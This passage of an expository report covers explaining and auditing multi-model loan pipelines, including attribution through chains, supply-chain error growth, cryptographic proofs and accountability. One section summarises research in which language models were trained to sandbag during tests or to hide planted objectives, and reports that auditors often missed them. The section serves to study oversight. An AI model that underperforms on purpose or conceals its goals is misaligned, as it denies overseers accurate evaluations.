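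If P and NP differ, these results rule out a method that is fast for every ensemble, but a particular bank's ensemble may be easy. If the bank turned each of the 23 inputs in FICO's data into a yes-or-no question, there would be about 8.4 million combinations, which a laptop could check. The hardness for two models depends on weights with many digits, so two scorecards with small whole-number points are also manageable, because a computer can list every pair of totals an applicant could reach. Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for a linear model that outputs yes or no, but for an additive model that outputs a number, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) reduces the calculation to one curve at a time.

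The results also concern votes, whereas in a chain one model's output becomes another's input. A chain can be easier to analyse if every stage is linear and passes on its raw score, because the whole chain is then one linear model, as in the income example. But a chain can also be as hard to analyse as anything in the table, because a neural network is a chain of linear steps with simple nonlinear functions between them, and all five questions are hard for a single neural network. Some pipelines also contain votes that aren't labelled as such. For example, a bank that requires applicants to pass two separate scorecards has, in effect, two models that must both vote yes.

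### Passing credit back along a chain

If one organisation could run every model in the loan pipeline, it could treat them as a single function and estimate Shapley values for the original data. Chen and colleagues designed their method, which passes explanations back through a pipeline, for companies that refuse to share their models.

The companies first agree on a comparison person, the baseline. The bank divides the difference between the applicant's result and the baseline's among its own model's inputs, including the vendors' scores. It then sends each vendor the credit for that vendor's score. The vendor works out how much each of its own inputs contributed to the change in the score, and divides the credit in the same proportions. If some of those inputs are scores, it passes their credit back to the models that produced them. Repeating this for many baselines and averaging gives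 the final attribution.

In symbols, let h_i be the i-th of k models, f_i the output of the chain up to and including that model, x the applicant and b the baseline. φ(h_i) divides the change in h_i's output among its inputs, and ψ_i is the credit those inputs receive for the final result:

ψ_k = φ(h_k)

ψ_i = φ(h_i) × ψ_{i+1} / (f_i(x) − f_i(b)), for i = k − 1, …, 1

Where a score is the same for the applicant and the baseline, the method sets the fraction to zero.

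Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the attributions at every stage add up to the whole difference in the final result. The bank's own attributions add up to this difference. A vendor's attributions add up to the change in its score, so dividing them by that change and multiplying by the credit the score received makes them add up to that credit. The total therefore stays the same at each earlier stage. A score that doesn't change receives no credit, so the rule about zero doesn't discard any.

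The method gives the right answer in the income example. For an applicant earning $4,000 a month, compared with a baseline of $3,000, the bank attributes +3 to the bureau's score and −4 to income as a direct input. The bureau then attributes that +3 to income, so income's total is −1. The method produces exact Shapley values whenever every model in the chain is linear.

Real scores usually feed into something less simple, such as a model in which the score has no effect until it passes a threshold. Suppose the vendor's score is 2a + b, and the bank's output is the score minus 1, or zero if that is negative. An applicant with a = 1 and b = 1 has a score of 3 and an output of 2, while a baseline with a = 0 and b = 0 has zero for both. The bank credits the score with 2, and the vendor divides this in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives 1.33 to a and 0.67 to b. To get the exact values, an analyst changes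 the inputs in both orders and averages what each input adds to the output. If a changes first, it adds 1 and b then adds 1. If b changes first, it adds nothing and a then adds 2. The averages are 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b.

Here the method exaggerates b somewhat, but it can also miss an effect. Suppose the score is a − b, where a stands for a long credit history and b for a late payment, and the bank's output is the score, or zero if the score is negative. The applicant's history and late payment cancel out, so her score is 0, the same as the baseline's, and the method assigns zero to both inputs. The exact values are 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b. The chained explanation leaves out that her output would have been 1 without the late payment, which she would want to know.

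The explanation also depends on how the calculation is split between companies' models. If the bank bought the vendor and computed max(0, 2a + b − 1) in a single model with exact Shapley values, no applicant's result would change, but the contributions attributed to a and b would change from 1.33 and 0.67 to 1.5 and 0.5. An auditor comparing two lenders' explanations could mistake a difference in how they split the calculation for a difference in how they treat applicants.

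In their test on the home-equity data, Chen and colleagues used boosted trees for both the fraud score and the bank's model, and a neural network for the credit score. They explained the results for 1,000 applicants, using 100 baselines for each. When they passed the attributions back through the scores, they found that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the number of months since the last delinquency.

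A low value for that last input counted in the applicant's favour, probably because FICO's data use a negative code for people who have never been delinquent. An auditor who didn't know the code might conclude that the model rewarded recent missed payments, so auditors need the column definitions to interpret even a correct attribution to the original data.

To check the attributions, the researchers replaced each applicant's five most important inputs with average values and measured how far the prediction moved. Their method did about as well as the best of three general-purpose tools that need access to the whole pipeline, and it was several orders of magnitude faster than the two most accurate of them. This is good evidence that the method finds inputs that matter, but weaker evidence that it assigns each input the right share, because it could rank the inputs correctly and still get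 their shares wrong.

The companies must also use the same baselines. In the example with the score 2a + b, if the vendor used a baseline with a = 0.5 and b = 0, its attributions would be 1 and 1. These add up to 2, although the bank saw the score rise by 3. Each input would be passed back a credit of 0.67, and a third of the total credit would be missing. In practice, every company would need a file on the same 100 comparison people, which raises questions of privacy and coordination.

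In the 2022 published version of the paper, Chen and colleagues say the method gives biased estimates of true Shapley values, and they recommend it for debugging models and finding leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an exact method to completion or using interpretable models. But they say neither is feasible when the models are proprietary credit scores, so their method is weakest as evidence where a lender is most likely to need it.

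### How errors grow with the length of the chain

The discussion so far has assumed that suppliers explain their own models perfectly. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when they don't. Its example is a hiring tool that relies on other companies to process CVs and recommendation letters. Each company describes its model using slopes, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Companies estimate the slopes by querying the model at points close to the case in question, as the common tool LIME does, so every estimate contains some error.

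A company combines the explanations by multiplying the slopes along each route from an input to the output, then adding the results. Multiplying the slopes lets errors build up. In the income example, the route through the score contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and the direct route contributes −4, so the total is −1.

The theorem covers a straight chain of d models. It compares the explanation pieced together from the suppliers' reports with the end-to-end explanation, which someone with access to the whole chain could compute. If D_d is the average squared error of the supplier furthest upstream and D_1 that of the final explanation, then

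D_1 ≤ C₃^(d−1) × D_d + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + C₃² + … + C₃^(d−2))

The constants are C₃ = C₁ + nσ² and C₄ = C₂nσ². Here σ² is the variance of the error in each reported slope, and n is a dimension of the table of slopes. C₁ limits how strongly any one stage can amplify a change, and C₂ limits the size of the true explanation.

In the simplest case, each stage passes one number to the next and has a true slope of 1, so C₁, C₂ and n are all 1. The error then equals the bound, which is (1 + σ²)^d − 1. The table shows the square root of this value, which is the typical error of the combined slope.

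| Typical error at each stage | 1 stage | 2 stages | 4 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 120% | 288% |

Exponential growth in error can therefore be slow when each supplier is accurate, but severe when suppliers are inaccurate. The longest route in the loan pipeline passes through only two statistical components, for example from the repayment records through the credit score to the default model. With 10% errors, the combined explanation would still be useful, but with 50% errors it could easily get the direction of an effect wrong.

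If each stage damps the changes it receives, so that C₃ is below 1, the bound levels off. But the effect the auditor wants to measure also shrinks along the chain, so the error may still grow relative to that effect.

The theorem assumes that the models are smooth, so that slopes exist, and that the neighbourhood around the case is very small. It doesn't apply directly to the boosted trees many lenders use, because their output moves in jumps and its slope is zero almost everywhere. The errors must also be random, average to zero and be independent of everything upstream. If four suppliers in a row each understate the effect of a late payment by 10%, the combined explanation shows only 66% of that effect, and averaging over applicants won't correct this.

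*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes another way for errors to accumulate. In its worst-case pipeline, each claim comes either from retrieved documents or from a model's memory, and no attribution method with a limited budget can tell which. If a claim comes from memory 5% of the time at each stage, the expected error over four stages is at least 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. But this pipeline was designed for the proof to defeat attribution, so the figure doesn't estimate the error in an ordinary pipeline.

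Hopkins and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each model could have several suppliers, which had suppliers of their own. The models were small neural networks trained on artificial data with 12 inputs. For 100 cases in each of 50 trials, the researchers computed one end-to-end explanation with LIME and pieced together another from LIME explanations of the separate models. The longer and wider the supply chain, the more the two explanations pointed in different directions.

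They then measured how far a person would have to move in the direction each explanation recommended before the decision changed. The distance was consistently longer for the pieced-together explanations. The reason is geometric. If the boundary between refusal and approval is a straight line and the shortest route to it is 10 units long, someone who sets off at 37 degrees to that route has to travel 12.5 units, and someone who sets off at 60 degrees has to travel 20. For an applicant, the extra distance might mean paying off a loan that had little effect on the decision.

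The data were artificial, and the end-to-end explanations were estimates, made from as few as 50 queries each. The simulation supports the theorem's prediction about length and extends it to width, but it doesn't show how far off a real lender's explanations would be.

### Finding the stage that decided

An auditor may also want to know which stage was responsible for a decision, but a pipeline's own written explanation can point to the wrong one. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits an experimental pipeline that looks for money laundering in Bitcoin transactions. One language model gathers evidence and another retrieves passages from regulations. A third, the judge, gives a verdict with a written justification, and a gate cancels the judge's flag if the cited passages don't support it. Separately, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a digital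 wallet with a risk score of at least 0.90.

The researchers reran the pipeline on 120 cases with different components switched off. When switched off, a judge gives no verdict, a gate lets every flag through, and a rule never fires. The researchers then calculated Shapley values for the components instead of the inputs, so each value is a component's average effect on the probability of a flag.

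| Cases | Fixed rule | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 legitimate transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 transactions linked to wallets labelled illicit | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The pipeline flagged a case with a probability of 0.587, and the rule accounted for about 94% of that. The judge raised flags only on legitimate transactions, and the gate cancelled most of those flags. Someone who read the judge's justifications would have studied the reasoning of a component that had little effect on the outcome. The same could happen in the loan pipeline if the bank had a language model draft its refusal letters. A letter might discuss the applicant's debts at length when the 8% cut-off had already determined the refusal.

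Removing an input from one stage doesn't necessarily remove its influence. The judge normally received the transaction's risk score and tended to follow it, so the researchers hid the score from it. But the model that gathered the evidence had already received the score and investigated differently because of it. A classifier could still distinguish high-scoring from low-scoring legitimate transactions, with an AUC of 0.80, using features such as the number of wallet lookups. An auditor given an explanation of the judge alone would correctly learn that it never received the score, but could wrongly infer that the score had no effect on it.

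Responsibility can also depend on how an auditor defines it. In a variation, Chaughule and colleagues added a second rule that cleared a flag if every linked wallet looked safe. In some cases the gate had already cancelled the judge's flag, so the new rule had no effect. Its Shapley value in those cases was still −1/6, because the judge, the gate and the rule can be switched on in six orders, and in one of them (judge, rule, gate) the rule removes the flag. An analysis of what actually happened gives the rule no responsibility. That analysis suits an auditor investigating one person's complaint, while the Shapley value is more useful to one deciding whether the bank could do without the gate.

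The 94% comes from one pipeline with a fairly small language model as the judge, so it isn't evidence about other systems. The method is easier to apply elsewhere, because it requires records of each component's output and the ability to rerun the pipeline with some outputs replaced, but not the weights of any model. For example, a bank could replace the applicant's fraud score of 12 with a neutral value, rerun the loan pipeline, and see whether her application is still refused.

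### Better access, shorter chains or stricter suppliers

Hopkins and colleagues argue that errors grow because companies can't examine their suppliers' models and so rely on the suppliers' explanations. An auditor with end-to-end access could instead measure how each original input affects the final decision. She could do this without seeing inside any model, by sending altered files through the whole pipeline and reading the results.

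The obstacle is that one LIME explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and Hopkins and colleagues assume that companies wouldn't pay for them unless they had to. If a vendor charged 10 cents for each score, 1,000 queries would cost $100. That is a lot to spend on every refused applicant, but an auditor could examine 200 sampled files for $20,000. The bureau and the fraud vendor would also have to agree to score altered files. An end-to-end explanation also doesn't show which stage is at fault. It might show that changing the employer's name on the payslip alters the decision, but the auditor would then have to examine the individual stages to find out why.

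A bank can also shorten the chain. In the income example, it could replace both models with "minus the income" without changing any decision, and there would be no separate explanations to combine. This is an example of what Gauderis and colleagues call compressive refinement, which restructures a system into simpler parts without changing what the system does. Real models can seldom be simplified so neatly. If the bureau would sell its repayment records, the bank could instead drop the bureau's score and train its default model directly on those records. This would remove one set of explanation errors, but the default model would have many more inputs, and it might be less accurate if the bureau's model had been trained on far more borrowers.

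If the chain has to stay as it is, Hopkins and colleagues advise policymakers to set tighter error limits for suppliers as the chain gets longer. In the simple case with slopes of 1, the typical error of the final explanation stays at 20% if each supplier's error is about 14% in a chain of two, 10% in a chain of four and 6% in a chain of ten. If the errors come only from sampling, halving them takes four times as many queries, so each supplier in the chain of four would need four times as many queries as a single company working alone, and each in the chain of ten about ten times as many. Someone would also have to check that the suppliers met the limit, which again requires access to their models.

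For the loan pipeline, testing a sample of files from end to end looks like the best use of an auditor's budget. The chain is already short, and a limit on errors would be hard to enforce against a credit bureau that serves hundreds of lenders. The suppliers' explanations would still help the auditor find which stage produced a suspicious result.

Some stages can't be separated. The company that sells the payslip reader may have built it by further training another company's model, which mixes the two companies' contributions in the same weights. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) borrows the image of a blended soup for such supply chains and lists the blending among the obstacles to auditing them. More precisely, Hopkins and colleagues say that different combinations of earlier components could have produced a final model with the same behaviour, so nobody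 can work back from that behaviour to what each company contributed. An auditor can still test the payslip reader as a single stage, but she can't get an explanation of each company's share.

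## What can auditors learn from explanations, and when can they trust them?

An auditor who can only query a model may need hundreds of queries to find out whether it uses an applicant's age. If every decision comes with an explanation, she may need far fewer, provided the explanations are true.

### How explanations can shorten an audit

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) calculated how much explanations reduce the number of test applications an auditor needs for two simple kinds of model. The auditor sends invented applications to the model's owner, who returns a decision and an explanation for each. She wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one input, meaning that two applications that differ only in that input can receive different decisions.

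Without explanations, she can send such pairs at random until one receives two different decisions. If this happens for 1% of all possible pairs, she needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. In general, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to (1/ε) log(1/δ), where ε is the share of pairs that receive different decisions and δ is the risk of missing them all. If the model is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and approves anyone above a threshold, she can also choose queries that reveal the weights. The number of queries needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

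With a counterfactual explanation, an auditor needs only one query to learn the relative weights in a linear model. Suppose a bank puts every input on a standard scale and approves applicants when 3 × income + 4 × credit score + 0 × age is at least 10. An applicant with an income of 1, a credit score of 0.5 and an age of 2 gets 5 points, so the bank refuses the application. The most similar applicant it would approve has an income of 1.6, a credit score of 1.3 and the same age. The boundary between refusal and approval is flat, so the shortest route to it meets it at right angles, and each input changes along that route in proportion to its weight. Income rises by 0.6 and credit score by 0.8, a ratio of 3 to 4, while age stays the same because its weight is zero.

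One explanation therefore answers the question for every input. It also reveals the relative weights, which a vendor may want to keep secret. The method works only if the model is linear and the counterfactual is the nearest of all possible applications. If the bank suggests only changes that applicants can act on, age will stay the same in every counterfactual, even if the model uses it.

Other explanations help less. An anchor describes a range of values around the applicant within which everyone, or nearly everyone, gets the same decision. In the worst case, anchors save no queries. But in an experiment on US census data, typical anchors let the auditor estimate a linear model's weights more accurately with fewer than half the queries.

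For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. If the path doesn't include the input the auditor is interested in, she changes the value of an input that is on the path, which takes her down another branch. In the worst case, she has to explore the whole tree. Yadav and colleagues ran this search 1,000 times on trees of up to 15 levels and compared the average number of queries with that of random testing.

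| Data set | Input tested | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Sex | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit card default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | Type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

In the credit card tree, only 20 of the 1,030 nodes split on sex, so random pairs of applications seldom revealed its effect. An input that appears on a path might not affect the decision, because both branches might lead to the same result. The auditor should therefore confirm the effect with a pair of applications that differ only in that input.

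All these figures hold only if the owner tells the truth. If the owner answers every query from a model other than the one that makes the decisions, the auditor can't detect it. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, she has to check the explanations, which can take more queries than they save. Suppose an anchor states that 95% of applicants within a certain range are refused. The bound in *XAudit* implies that she needs about 18,400 samples to check that figure to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. She would need far fewer queries if she ignored the anchors and tested 299 random pairs. Part of a counterfactual is easier to check, since she can confirm with one query that the suggested change reverses the decision. But confirming that no smaller change would also reverse it can be computationally very hard.

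### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

In these calculations, the auditor already knows which input to ask about. Two older experiments suggest that explanations help less than one might expect when people have to find a mistake that nobody has pointed out.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw a black box, but both groups got the same predictions. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

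In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of a two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But participants who saw a model's weights corrected its price for an unusual three-bathroom apartment less than those who saw a black box. A second experiment with 750 people had the same result. In a third, participants made their own estimates before they heard about the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that the weights overloaded people with information, so they didn't notice that the apartment was unusual.

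This is a useful warning for the loan officer who reviews refusals. If she starts with the default model's weights, she may miss an obvious error, such as an annual salary entered as monthly income. She would do better to form a view of the file first, or to have software flag unusual values. Readable weights can still help an auditor who designs tests. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used them to work out which apartments the model would misprice, and they say this would have been harder with a black box.

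In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied flaws in training data by training image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible irrelevant signals. The table shows the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

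| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told what to look for, every type of explanation lowered the rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3. This suggests doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they didn't reject the model. When shown the training images, they doubted the sound model just as much. Only people who had been told about the possible flaws and been shown the importance of named concepts rated the flawed model below 3.

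Attributions also raised false alarms. In separate tests on X-rays, they tended to highlight a hospital tag even when the model did not rely on it, so an auditor could have faulted a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown flaws, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this.

Neither experiment tested professional auditors, and an experienced bank examiner might have a better idea of what to suspect. She would also have an easier search with credit data than with images, because almost anything in a photograph could be the irrelevant signal, whereas she can test each input in turn if a model has 23 named inputs.

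### Searches for planted flaws

Auditors of language models have no such list of suspects. Researchers test how well people can audit these models by planting a flaw in one and asking a team to find it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which had been trained to hide some of their ability during tests. The team had 160 person-hours to study the models' outputs and internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones.

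The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. This time it found the model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, when guessing would have averaged two and a half. This result doesn't establish a general success rate, because it comes from one team whose opponents had deliberately made the flaws hard to find. Other teams have done better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams in an earlier game discovered that a model had a hidden objective.

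Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a search once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to search 56 language models. The researchers had planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had trained the model not to admit to it. The agent searched each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every search with ten guesses. A search succeeded if any guess was right.

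With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of searches. The best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0% without access to the inside of the model. Tools that used internal access helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made little difference or lowered it slightly on the others.

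Sometimes the agent had the evidence but didn't understand it. One model wrote programs that merely memorised the answers to their tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for analysing a network from inside, found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, which is no longer among the most capable models, might have followed the clue. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an audit by how much access the auditor had. An auditor who has the weights but doesn't know what to look for may learn less than one with a good set of test cases.

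### When the explainer and the auditor have opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are useful to a developer looking for errors in her own model but can't be relied on in a dispute, such as one between a bank and an applicant it has refused a loan. The developer wants the most revealing explanation she can get, while the bank may prefer one that the applicant can't use to challenge the decision.

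Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, because there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit among its inputs. Several explanations may all be reasonable, so the bank can pick the one that suits it without lying. They identify four choices that give the bank this freedom.

| The bank's choice | Example |
|---|---|
| The method | Four methods explained the same model's prediction of one person's income. One gave a large share of the credit to age, while another gave the most to capital gains. |
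| Its settings | Counterfactual methods depend on how they measure distance. On German credit data, more than 100 different counterfactuals existed for each person. |
| The comparison data | In an artificial example, comparing a person with everyone instead of only her own group moved almost all the credit from one input to another. |
| The model | Two models agreed on 94% of diabetes cases, yet their attributions differed for a patient about whom they agreed. |

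For the bank with weights of 3, 4 and 0, the explanation depends on how the bank measures distance. If it measures in a straight line, the nearest approved applicant has both a higher income and a higher credit score. If it adds up the changes instead, the nearest one has the same income and a credit score of 1.75. Both answers are correct, but an auditor who applied the one-query test to the second would wrongly conclude that income doesn't matter.

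*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives a more troubling example. A lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had had a higher income, spent ten more years in her job and asked to borrow less. It doesn't mention that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bordt and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's owner can deliberately make explanations misleading.

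Most of the evidence in the table comes from individual cases, and Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that different methods sometimes agree closely. The examples show that a bank has a choice, but not how much difference the choice would make to a typical applicant.

### Fixed methods, readable models and wider access

A regulator could make three of the four choices in advance, for example by requiring every lender to use Shapley values with the same settings and the same group of comparison applicants. Bordt and colleagues object that nobody can show one reasonable method to be more correct than another. This objection is strong against treating the result as the true reason for a refusal, but weaker against setting a standard. Accounting rules also prescribe one of several reasonable ways to value an asset, partly so that a company can't switch methods whenever its profits fall. A fixed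 explanation method would similarly let an auditor compare lenders, and would stop lenders from choosing an explanation after a complaint arrives. However, each lender would still choose its model, which would give it some influence over the explanations.

Requiring an interpretable model would go further. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to such models, although in 2022 they knew of no research testing this between parties with opposed interests. A bank could still choose the scorecard whose reasons sound best, because Rudin and colleagues found on FICO's data that models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on different inputs. But those would be the reasons the scorecard actually uses, and an auditor could check the sums.

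Bordt and colleagues argue that once an auditor can query the model, she should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. For example, she could submit 1,000 files of her own, resubmit them with only the applicant's sex changed, and count how many decisions change. Explanations are more useful in *XAudit*, where one could replace hundreds of queries, because the two papers make different assumptions about the model's owner. Explanations can save the auditor a great deal of work if she can be sure they are genuine and knows how the bank produced them. Otherwise, checking them may take more work than they save.

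With the code, weights and training data, she can produce her own explanations, using the method and comparison group she prefers. She can also check whether the bank's explanation software works as described, and retrain the model to see how sensitive it is to the bank's choices. She still couldn't tell which of two reasonable attributions is right. This work also takes time and skilled staff, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an outsider could always re-examine a system built by a large team.

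For the loan pipeline, permission to retrain the default model may be more useful to an auditor than a copy of its weights. The auditor could retrain it without the fraud score and see which refusals become approvals. Taylor and colleagues also made progress only after they could train the models.

An auditor who sees only outputs also can't tell, however many queries she makes, whether the model she queries is the one used to decide customers' applications. *XAudit* suggests that the owner could give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer her queries. Cryptography offers a way to do without the third party.

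### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

To make a cryptographic commitment, the bank computes a short code from its model's weights and publishes it. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the bank can't later produce different weights that match it. The bank can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince someone that a statement about those weights is true without revealing them. Kroll and colleagues proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that organisations could use these tools to show that they had applied the same procedure to everyone, even if the procedure stayed secret.

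*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to explanations. It uses LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the decisions on invented cases similar to the applicant's. The inputs with the largest weights form the explanation.

The bank first commits to its model and to a secret random number. When a customer applies, she sends her own random number. The two numbers determine which nearby cases the bank generates, so neither side can choose them. The bank then returns a decision, an explanation and a proof. The proof shows that the bank generated the cases correctly, that the committed model made the decisions on them, and that the linear model fits those decisions as well as it should.

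Repeating the search for the best linear model inside a proof would be slow, so for the last step the bank supplies its solution and a lower limit on the error that any solution could achieve. If its solution has an error of 10.2 and the limit is 10.1, no other solution can be better by more than 0.1. The customer's software only has to check these two numbers.

On small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units, the slowest version of standard LIME took about 1.5 minutes to prove. Checking the proof took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. The researchers had to round the networks' weights, which reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. A typical proof took 1.17 minutes, so a bank would need about eight days to prove the explanations for 10,000 refusals on one server, or less on several. The method also worked on random forests with only five or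 six trees. A fraud vendor could use such a system to explain its score without revealing its model, if the model was small enough.

The payslip reader is much larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing proof system on a language model with seven billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) used a smaller model, TinyLlama, to test an approach that requires less computing. The owner commits to the whole computation but proves only a few randomly chosen parts. These proofs concern the model's output and don't include an explanation.

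| What the owner proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| A LIME explanation from a small network | 1.2 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| An output of a seven-billion-weight language model | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| An output of TinyLlama, every part | 20.9 minutes | 17.7 seconds |
| An output of TinyLlama, five random parts and both ends | 4.6 minutes | 1.7 seconds |

The TinyLlama test used a text of no more than eight tokens (words or pieces of words), far shorter than a payslip. Sampling cut the time by 78%, but checking five of the 45 parts open to sampling gives only an 11% chance of catching a single false one. The odds improve over many outputs. If a vendor falsified one part of each of 20 outputs, an auditor who sampled each output independently would have about a 91% chance of catching at least one false part.

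*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a much faster protocol, whose proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check. It opens only the values along a path through the network, but the proof has to include the weights on that path, so it reveals part of the model.

A full proof takes longer as the output grows. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, or more than 18 days for a text of 2,000 tokens. At that rate, if the payslip reader returned an income in five tokens, the proof would take more than an hour. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI systems in use, concludes that such proofs still require research and development, and that none of the four vendors it examined sells them. For now, checking the income against the payslip is far more practical.

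An explanation may be useless even when it comes with a valid proof. The applicant with a 9% default probability is close to the 8% cut-off, so the bank would probably approve some of the invented cases near her. For an applicant at 40%, it might refuse every nearby case. A linear model fitted to 300 identical decisions contains no information about which inputs matter. It would still score perfectly on *ExpProof*'s measure of faithfulness, which is how often the linear model and the original model agree on nearby cases.

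One remedy is to move away from the applicant in several directions until the decision changes, then explain the model at the nearest point where it does. In tests, these explanations were at least as faithful as the standard ones, but a proof took 4.85 minutes instead of 1.17. The explanations also describe the model's behaviour around an imaginary applicant, who may be very different from the real one.

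The proof also doesn't show that LIME was a good choice of method or that the bank trained its model properly. A separate proof of training could help with the second problem, and such proofs are becoming faster. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), certifying the outcome of a language model's training took 41 to 59 seconds, and checking the certificate took less than half a second. But even if a bank proved that it had trained its model exactly as stated on ten years of loans, those loans could still reflect unfair decisions.

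The proof also doesn't show that the model's inputs are correct. If the payslip reader recorded the applicant's income as $2,300 instead of $3,200, the bank could still prove that it had correctly explained the default model's decision based on the $2,300 figure.

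## Do explanations of every stage establish accountability?

Suppose the bank truthfully explains every stage of the applicant's refusal and attaches a cryptographic proof to each explanation. She would know how her income, her two scores and the 8% cut-off led to the refusal letter. But she would be no better off if nobody at the bank had to answer her objections and no regulator or court could make the bank reconsider.

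### What accountability requires

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition also fits a bank. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a superior, and it need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman usually can't force an agency to change, but a parliament can act on the ombudsman's findings. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because, without it, the actor is only volunteering information.

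| Part of the definition | In the loan pipeline | What explanations of the stages supply |
|---|---|---|
| An actor | The bank, its credit committee, the loan officer or a vendor | At most, the owner of each stage |
| A forum | A regulator, a court or the bank's board | Nothing |
| An obligation to answer | A law, a contract or an order from a superior | Nothing |
| Explanation | How the application led to a refusal | Much of it |
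| Justification | Why the bank predicts late payment, and why it refuses at 8% | Little |
| Questions and judgement | The forum decides whether the bank acted properly | Some of the evidence |
| Consequences | A fine, compensation or a reversed decision | Nothing |

The actor has to explain its conduct, which includes more than a model's computation. The bank also bought the fraud score, chose what counts as a default, and decided how many minutes the loan officer has for each refusal. An attribution for the default model doesn't explain any of these choices. Bovens similarly argues that transparency in general helps a forum but doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will examine what the actor discloses.

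The best argument for explaining every stage comes from what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a policy, outsiders often can't tell who did what. The loan pipeline involves four organisations. If the payslip reader misreads an applicant's income, the bank, the bureau and the fraud vendor can each truthfully say that their own models worked correctly. A regulator who can't examine each stage separately may never discover that the error came from the payslip reader.

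How much the regulator needs to know depends on whom it wants to hold responsible. Bovens describes four strategies: a forum, such as a regulator, can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or any member for what the organisation did, or each person for their own contribution. The last is the fairest, in his view, but requires the most evidence. A regulator that fines the bank for a wrongful refusal doesn't have to know which stage caused it, and can leave the bank to recover the money from its vendor.

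### Robodebt: a calculation anyone could follow

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation than a credit model, yet it ran for years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) describes how, from July 2016, an online system compared the earnings that welfare recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient didn't respond or left gaps, the system spread the total the employer had reported evenly across the fortnights in the period of employment.

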